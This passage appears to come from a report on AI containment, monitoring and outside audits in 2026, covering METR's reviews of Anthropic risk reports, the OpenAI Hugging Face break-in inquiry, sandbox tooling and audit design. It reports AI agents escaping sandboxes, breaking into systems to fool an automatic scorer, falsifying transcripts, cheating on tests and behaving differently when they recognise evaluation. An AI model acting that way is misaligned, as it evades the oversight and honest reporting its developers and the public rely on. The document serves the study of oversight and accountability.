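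That explanation works less well for July. By then OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, use Artifactory to move around the network and take administrator control of it, so the company no longer had to predict what the models could do. Yet when it made its two-day repair, it still assumed that closing the known holes would be enough.

The explanation hardly applies to Anthropic's hacking tests. The connection was open, so the models didn't need to break out of anything. Anthropic says they used basic techniques against weakly protected systems. The January incident involved an early version of a model that is now several generations old. Anthropic also knew that its models sometimes escaped sandboxes to finish a task, as it had said in the May article. Even a plan for much weaker models should have included a test of whether the environment was sealed.

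Hindsight could make all of this look more obvious than it was. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Security staff who watch hacking tests routinely see suspicious behavior. Judging the June 27 decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts were harmless.

AISI's case fits the labs' explanation best, but it also shows the explanation's limits. AISI's original decision may have been reasonable for weaker models, but AISI set no date for it to expire. Equifax's inspection device stopped working when its certificate lapsed, whereas a sandbox can become unsafe without changing, because the agent inside has become better at getting out. A clean test with last year's model is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox will contain this year's, whoever ran the test. Anthropic's new rules address this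 by having the model that is about to be tested attack the sandbox first.

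## Outside reviews of AI labs' monitoring and risk reports

An inspector's score for a defense contractor can be compared with the score the contractor gave itself. The closest equivalent at AI labs is a handful of reviews in which outsiders read a lab's argument that its models are safe, saw some of the private evidence behind it, and reached their own conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two such reviews of Anthropic in spring 2026. Both times, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence was weaker than Anthropic had made it sound.

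### The risk of sabotage

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that helped cause a later catastrophe. It looked at eight ways this could happen, such as hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or skewing decisions inside governments, and concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible."

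METR agreed with that conclusion. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also graded the four claims behind the conclusion, then graded them again after Anthropic revised the report.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the original | METR after revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | Agreed |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals | Agreed | Agreed |
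| The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The model's limited abilities, combined with monitoring, made ambitious harm very difficult | Agreed, but found significant faults in the reasoning | Agreed, but found significant faults in the reasoning |

The main dispute was over the third claim. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR expected Opus 4.6 to notice that many of Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behavior. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in 5, although METR had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. METR reasoned that if Anthropic's tests had missed small problems, they might have missed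 larger ones.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably reveal dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic saw a draft of the review on February 25 and sent back a revised report on March 3. METR then withdrew six minor objections and two of its eight significant ones. One of the significant objections it withdrew was that Anthropic had mostly considered dangerous goals that arise in reinforcement learning, when other stages of training might produce them too. The other was that Anthropic hadn't said clearly enough what abilities a model would need for sabotage. The two main disagreements remained.

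METR also advised Anthropic to monitor close to 100% of its Claude Code use, up from 10%. At the end of August, after the break-ins during its hacking tests, Anthropic said it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. METR's advice may have contributed, but Anthropic announced the change as part of its response to the break-ins.

In a separate exercise, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the sabotage report's main claims. Published defenses for AI models also generally do worse when other researchers test them than in their creators' own tests.

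### Doubting the tests but accepting the conclusion

METR could doubt Anthropic's tests and still agree with the conclusion because it thought the risk was low to begin with. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, METR thought *d*, the chance that the tests would find a problem that exists, was lower than Anthropic did. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals. A clean result lowers that chance to 0.4% if the tests would reveal such goals 80% of the time, and to 1.6% if they would reveal them only 20% of the time. Someone might call either figure very low.

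The disagreement would matter more for a more worrying model. If the initial chance were 20%, the same two sets of tests would leave risks of 4.8% and 16.7%. These invented figures illustrate why a lab that misjudges its tests can be right about one model and badly wrong about a later one.

METR accepted the conclusion but wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had carried out the January break-in that Anthropic discovered only in August. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence when nobody has searched thoroughly for unknown ones.

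### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's second review covered the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger that AI might automate research and development. If AI could do the work of scientists, dangerous fields might advance much faster. Anthropic argued that the automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, and that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show what the model couldn't do, so the company relied mainly on the survey.

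In May, METR wrote of Anthropic's report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations had found the model incapable of the relevant work in key fields and nobody had credibly reported otherwise after months of public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons to distrust the survey:

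- The most reassuring answer available was that the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer.
- The table containing the key question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see," which may have nudged people toward the expected answer.
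- In METR's earlier research on software developers, people were poor judges of how AI affected their work.

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument as a whole. It argued that even if the survey was right that AI could not fully automate research, AI might still speed research up dramatically, for example if humans chose the direction and AI did everything else.

At first, three of the sixteen employees thought the model could probably be made into a replacement within three months, and two thought this was already possible. Anthropic questioned these five again, then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection.

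METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on the people it spoke to, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. A subtler problem is that Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers. If the question misled several of them, it may also have misled some of the other eleven, whose mistakes would have gone uncorrected.

One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers, and learned of the error from Anthropic during the second review. Outsiders who work from a lab's summary can easily repeat the lab's errors.

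METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR dropped those two objections in an updated review but kept its main objections to the survey.

Anthropic was therefore overconfident in its evidence but, as far as METR could tell, correct about the risk. By contrast, when inspectors checked defense contractors' self-scores, they found that many of the controls were missing.

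### Errors in the labs' own tools

Some of the flaws were in the software and experiments Anthropic used for its safety work. The most serious involved filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. These filters did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and had raised its rating of the related risk, though no higher than "low."

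Like Equifax's inspection device, the filters may have been well designed, but they weren't running where they were needed. Anthropic could have caught this by regularly sending a harmless test message through each kind of account.

METR was reviewing Anthropic's February risk report while the filters were still off, but it did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Reading them might not have revealed the gap anyway, since Anthropic didn't know about it. A favorable review of one part of a risk report is not evidence about the parts the reviewers didn't examine.

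Anthropic told METR privately about other errors. The system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its test results, included experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious side task. Anthropic later found problems with these experiments and thought the model was probably worse at the task than the card had suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic had also scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of the environments. After learning this, Anthropic had people do a basic check of those.

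| Error at Anthropic | Time before it was found or corrected | Where it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon filters off for contractors | About 11 months | Anthropic's August risk report |
| Open internet connection in hacking tests | Up to about 7 months | Anthropic's posts in July and September |
| Missing survey answer counted as a no | About 2 months | METR's May review |
| Faulty tests of secret side tasks | Unknown | METR's March review |
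| Scan that skipped 4% of training environments | Unknown | METR's March review |

In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected to the delay in finding the break-ins. It said the earliest known one had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January break-in went undetected for even longer.

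These errors don't show that Anthropic is more careless than its rivals. It published unusually detailed risk reports and answered more than two dozen questions from METR about one of them, so outsiders had more chances to learn about its mistakes. Three of the five errors in the table are public because METR wrote about them. A lab that published less and had no reviewer might have the same faults but far fewer known errors.

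### Anthropic's power over the reviews

During this trial of the review process, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of either review. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

METR reports that Anthropic used these powers very little. In the March review, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. In the May review, Anthropic removed nothing. METR also read the unredacted sabotage report and agreed that the public would have learned little about the risk from the five redacted passages. However, METR thought Anthropic could have released part of one.

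A lab's veto can distort the public record even if the lab never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get it published. METR had some protection because it was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people could have asked why if a review had failed to appear. METR also published a finding that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, so the veto didn't prevent serious criticism.

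Anthropic has not sought an outside review every time. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review of the August risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Of these cases, this comes closest to a lab leaving an available outside check unused, but no public evidence shows that the trust's reason was confidence in the report.

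### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the study in detail.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to hide their actions. The agreement covered June 26 to July 13, but almost all the data came from July 7 onward. The investigators were not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, the wider security damage, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. OpenAI could redact any private information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry.

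Shortly before, METR had set out what a thorough investigation should involve, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators got only part of what METR had described.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95% of the agents |
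| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the relevant message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behavior were out of scope |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner, and this one was closer to that.

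OpenAI originally planned for two days and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. It invited the investigators back twice, and on the third visit it added 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search, in which the agents had used the message board. Before the third visit, the investigators had seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used. They substantially revised their findings after each return visit.

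The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They could not have read the millions of words of transcripts themselves in six days. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that they were slow to catch its mistakes. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule this out.

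The outside investigators' findings changed the public account. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a hacking test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsified entries they found were small experiments, but the finding matters for monitoring because labs that review transcripts normally assume they are accurate.

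Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report did not include the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. The investigators described the instructions but did not reproduce them in full.

### Was it independent?

Critics say the inquiry wasn't independent, because OpenAI chose the period it covered, restricted the questions and controlled what the investigators could publish. The investigators also had a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, which could refuse to invite them again. Some critics also think it absurd to investigate misbehaving agents with one of the models that had misbehaved. In their view, the arrangement gave OpenAI the publicity of an independent inquiry without the scrutiny.

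The investigators dispute some of this and acknowledge the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, such as some information about how it had trained and used the research model. They also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone of their drafts in response to OpenAI's comments. They found the staff forthcoming and thought the inquiry set an excellent precedent for outside investigation. OpenAI also invited them back twice, which counts against the idea that it wanted to keep them from learning much.

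The investigation's narrow scope seems a bigger problem than OpenAI's power to redact. The investigators could tell readers when OpenAI had removed something important, but they had agreed to leave some questions out, and they gave no verdict on OpenAI's sandbox, its monitoring or its response to the early warnings. They also didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking it was outside their remit. So there has been no outside check of OpenAI's statement that its current monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before the break-in.

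METR had more freedom in some of its other work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR said the report disclosed any redactions by the companies that were important to its conclusions. Studying four companies at once makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, although each still decides whether to take part.

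### The dismissed researchers

About five weeks after the inquiry's report came out, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

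OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

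Korbak said that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but had given no more details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired him, Korbak and Wang for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said that they had followed the working norms of the time and that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that employees no longer knew what they could safely say to outsiders.

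They also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. A company may reasonably dismiss people who disclose secrets, even to help a safety review. But an employee who had permission to work with METR might have had to guess what they could share. Both could be partly true if the policy was clear about secrets in general but vague about what employees could tell invited investigators.

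The firings came too late to affect the Hugging Face inquiry but could affect the next one. Wijk and colleagues couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on employees to explain the data and find more of it. An employee who fears being fired may answer only the question asked, and an outsider often won't know what else to ask for. Whoever is right about the three researchers, OpenAI could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing before each review on what its staff may share.

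## Shared tools, common standards and outside audits

METR and the other reviewers depended on what the labs chose to show them. Many proposed reforms would make outside checks more regular, and others would have labs use the same software or meet the same standard. A lab can adopt any one of these reforms without the others. AISI, for instance, publishes software that many evaluators use to contain AI agents, but agents in its own tests attacked real people in July 2026 because the institute had deliberately left them connected to the internet.

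### A common toolkit for evaluators

AISI's *Inspect* is a free framework for testing language models. Evaluators can use it to write multi-step tests, give the model tools, score the results and keep a log. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to the main code, and a companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made tests.

In August 2025 the institute added sandboxes. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* says its engineers found existing sandboxes too limited. Some could run Python code securely, for example, but didn't let the agent use files or the internet, which a realistic test may require. So AISI wrote its own, as OpenAI later did for Codex on Windows. AISI then gave its code away.

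Inspect runs outside the sandbox. When the model asks to run a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and reads the result, so nothing should happen in the sandbox unless Inspect started it. Evaluators can choose simple containers, which are quick to set up but share the host machine's operating system, or full virtual machines for the riskiest tests. A guide helps them decide which tools the model may use, how well to protect the host machine, and what the agent may reach over the network.

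AISI helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing center, CAISI, to adopt these sandboxes. Apollo, which tests models for deception among other things, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR also moved its evaluations to Inspect from Vivaria, a platform it had built itself. These are only two organizations, but both gave up their own software for something better, which is not what the IKEA effect would predict. But METR also went on to build and publish a new platform, based on Inspect, for running large evaluations.

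Shared code can get more scrutiny than private code, but the toolkit's 240 contributors are not all security reviewers, and most people who add a feature to a toolkit have no reason to attack its sandbox. AISI has done some sandbox testing itself. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform could work out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's countermeasures.

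If AISI, CAISI and METR all test a model with the same software and find nothing alarming, their agreement is also weaker evidence than if they had used different software. A scoring error in Inspect could mislead all three, much as the students' programs in the missile-defense experiment failed on the same inputs.

### When everyone has the same flaw

The cryptographic library OpenSSL had a famous failure for a shared security tool. In March 2012 its maintainers released a version with a feature called a heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The code did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive nearby data from the server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

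Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL's public code, was there for two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found it. Netcraft, an internet survey company, estimated that the flaw affected about 17% of secure web servers, or half a million, when it was announced in April 2014. Although anyone could have read the faulty code, hardly anyone was paid to do so. The OpenSSL project had one full-time developer and said it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies began funding it properly only after Heartbleed.

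In an invented example, five labs each build a sandbox, and each sandbox independently has a 10% chance of a serious leak in a year. If the labs share one sandbox instead, it gets more checking and its chance of a serious leak falls to 4%, but a leak affects all five labs.

| | Five separate sandboxes | One shared sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number of labs with a leak** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Chance that at least one lab has a leak** | 41% | 4% |
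| **Chance that all five labs have a leak** | 1 in 100,000 | 4% |

If a single escaped agent could do terrible harm, the chance of at least one leak matters most, and sharing is much safer. Sharing looks worse if the main fear is that every lab fails in the same week, leaving no unaffected lab to help. The average is lower only because the shared sandbox is checked better than the private ones, and it would otherwise stay at 0.5.

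AI labs already share some suppliers without getting much of that benefit. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that all four of Anthropic's known break-ins during hacking tests happened in evaluations from the same outside partner. The Next Web had earlier reported three breaches at three labs, all linked to one vendor. The article describes this as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. A private supplier's customers can see their own tests but, unlike Inspect's users, can't read one another's bug reports. Each customer may also assume that another has already checked the basics.

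### Would better sandboxes be enough?

The cryptographer Matthew Green addressed this question in September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and the incidents he recounts offer some evidence for both sides.

Some of OpenAI's trouble came from poor maintenance. Green notes that when the company rebuilt its Artifactory server in early July, it did not repair a flaw in the server's Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. OpenAI could have fixed this without any new ideas about containment. But agents also kept finding new ways out. Later in September, OpenAI paused some training of its latest internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Green adds that outside researchers were still finding traces of agents' activity on public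 websites, so nobody had a full count of the escapes.

Standard components may also offer less protection than they used to, because attackers are now more capable. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes someone who tested GPT-5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine and concluded that an off-the-shelf one can't contain an agent that is good at hacking, because it has too many features. Even support for a display gives the agent more code to attack. Anthropic trusted its standard parts because they had survived years of attacks, but most of those attackers were human. One person's test doesn't show that every virtual machine is unsafe, but it does suggest that a component's record before 2026 is weaker evidence of its security than it seems, and that evaluators should test it again with current models.

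Better isolation would not prevent some other failures. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent that canceled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class for its user. The agent had permission to use the booking system, which let any user cancel anyone's booking. Even a perfect sandbox with access to that system would have allowed the cancellation. Claude Cowork's traffic filter had a similar weakness because it did not check whose account received the data.

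Of the four containment failures with detailed public accounts in 2026, only OpenAI's involved agents breaking through a barrier by finding unknown flaws. A stronger sandbox might have held those agents for longer. To prevent the other three failures, somebody would have had to test a connection, question a decision or limit what the agent could do with its access.

### What the standards require

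A common standard could require everyone to take those steps, whichever software they use. Several organizations have published guidance, but little of it would let an inspector determine whether a particular sandbox passes.

- **NIST** keeps a large catalog of security controls for US agencies, and in August 2025 it proposed versions adapted to AI, including some for single agents and for groups of agents. Many controls in the catalog have blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often to review a rule.
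- **The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI**, from July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for sandboxes to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out, without setting a test that a sandbox must pass. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, but makes an exception if a company has searched and can't find qualified ones.
- **The Frontier Model Forum**, a group that leading AI companies founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members evaluate models and use outside assessors. The reports describe good practice and bind nobody.

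Governments are also developing shared guidance on AI testing. In July 2026, a network of nine countries and the European Union finished its first guidance on evaluating AI, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Australia's cyber security agency has published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. In October AISI set out practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

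CoSAI's list is much more specific. CoSAI advises organizations to treat every permitted connection as a possible leak, including the connection to the AI model itself, which would have covered the Cowork flaw. It also recommends having a program confirm before each run that no forbidden traffic can get out, which would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests. Its other recommendations include alarms for blocked attempts and passwords that expire when a task ends. An inspector could check most of these in an afternoon. But the list is voluntary too, and CoSAI points out that several of the recommended controls were still only plans at the leading labs.

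One reason to leave the details of regulation to companies is that detailed rules go out of date. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, takes this approach. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law lets developers design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. It has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. This approach avoids writing a bad rule into law before anyone understands the risk, but it also lets the company that built the controls write much of the standard for judging them. The result therefore depends heavily on the quality of the verification, and Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

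### A standard with a hidden key

A precise, official standard can still be unsafe. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers that programs use to make secret keys. One of its four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency.

The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes every round. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. In each round the method computes *sQ* and releases most of it as random output, then computes *sP* to make the next secret. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could take the output, fill in the missing part by trying about 65,000 possibilities, and multiply by *d*:

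*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the next secret, and with it all later output. (This *d* is unrelated to the *d* for a test's chance of finding a flaw.)

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007, but they could not tell whether anyone knew *d*. NIST kept the method in the standard and did not advise against using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents that suggested a deliberate back door. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in a widely used library. Customers of that library had bought from a respected supplier, and the cryptography followed a government standard, so a laboratory testing it against that standard would have had no reason to fail it.

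Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used the same method but replaced the standard's *Q* with its own, which did not protect it either. In 2012 an intruder changed that number in Juniper's code, which would have let anyone who knew the matching *d* read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found the change.

Because NIST published the design of Dual_EC_DRBG, two outside researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, were able to find the problem within about a year. But nobody was obliged to act on their warning. A company or agency with a stake in an AI containment standard would have no secret number to plant in it, but could write in a convenient exception. Publishing the drafts and requiring a reply to serious objections would make that harder.

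### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit can also go wrong because the auditor wants to be hired again. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules. In the new system:

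- The researchers assigned each auditor to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were more accurate.

Auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particles in smoke. The technicians also measured emissions at plants under these rules and found that 59% were over the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below it. In the terms used earlier, these audits had a *d* of at most about 0.12 (7 ÷ 59), and more than half of the plants with a clean report were over the limit.

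Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement didn't just come from using more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

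The reform changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. But it does show that a technically qualified auditor from outside the company can be nearly useless.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. It commits them to internal controls, outside assessments and oversight by an independent board committee. The government announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

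The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must also announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for them by January 31, 2027. Companies will also aim to have the board committee meet by January 31.

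The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they must settle the standards that the auditors might check. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as calling these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, an auditor could truthfully report that a lab meets a standard that the lab had made easy to meet. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, but the announcement doesn't specify how well they must work.

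| | Old system in Gujarat | Experimental system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random | The AI company |
| **Who pays** | The plant | A central fund | Presumably the AI company |
| **Who rechecks the audit** | Nobody routinely | Independent technicians | Nobody, as far as announced |
| **Who sees the findings** | The regulator | The regulator | The company's board committee, with no announced duty to publish |
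| **What happens on default** | The regulator can penalize the plant | The regulator can penalize the plant | No announced penalty |

Under the accord, companies choose and pay their own auditors, as plants did in the Gujarat system that failed. The accord is weaker than that system on publication and penalties, because Gujarat's auditors at least reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Stan notes that the accord's new dates don't include a deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and meet its commitment before the auditor had examined anything.

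Some auditors have made similar complaints. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assessments, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may do the work, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a lab's controls and then assess them. Another auditor warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careless auditors will undercut careful ones unless there are rules. Both would probably gain business from stricter rules, but the experiment in Gujarat gives independent reasons to take their complaints seriously.

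By September, Anthropic had already chosen the consulting company Accenture as an outside evaluator, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Accenture is also a business partner. In December 2025, the two companies announced a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude with clients. Accenture therefore has more to lose from an unfavorable finding than the audit fee, though this doesn't mean it will hide bad news.

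Anthropic has promised more on publication than the accord calls for. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company, with the right to publish and about as much access as its own risk teams have. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavorable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two skeptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, fears that evaluators who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will become friends with the staff. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

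Even a weak audit requirement may help if labs skip checks because they are in a hurry. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster model testing and that the tests then went ahead without adequate security checks. This is one of the few public accounts of why a lab left out a check, and it suggests haste more than confidence. A fixed date for completing an audit would counter that pressure, but the accord sets a date only for hiring the auditor.

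### Could AI audits work like the ones in Gujarat?

An AI lab is harder to audit than a chimney's smoke, partly because no instrument measures whether a model has dangerous goals. A technician can get an accurate smoke reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney. A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko describes an August study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that gave models the same tasks but varied who they seemed to be working for. The models were slightly more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs.

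However, some parts of an audit have right answers. A second team can check whether a test environment is sealed or whether a filter runs on every kind of account. Such repeat checks would have covered several of the 2026 failures. Planting known faults would give an estimate of an auditor's *d*, as it does for a builder's.

Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and few such people work outside the labs. The Pentagon cited a shortage of assessors as one reason for suspending its outside assessments of contractors. But six companies need far fewer auditors than the Pentagon's contractors do. The companies could pay into a common fund, and a government body could assign auditors from a short list, excluding any that sell other services to the lab being audited. The Federal Trade Commission has some of this control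 under its order against Zoom, which lets the agency reject the assessor Zoom proposes.

There is fair reason to expect some AI evaluators to do better than an obscure auditor in Gujarat, because they have more reputation to lose. METR's reputation depends on its independence, and defenders of the present arrangement can point out that it criticized Anthropic even though Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Arthur Andersen also had a good reputation when it approved Enron's accounts, and a lab that picks its own evaluator doesn't have to pick METR.

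A yearly audit would also miss a control that fails the following month. Desai mentions a new service from two audit and certification bodies that combines an ordinary security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Labs would need to retest sandboxes whenever they have a more capable model, which may be before the next quarterly test.

### When building in-house makes sense

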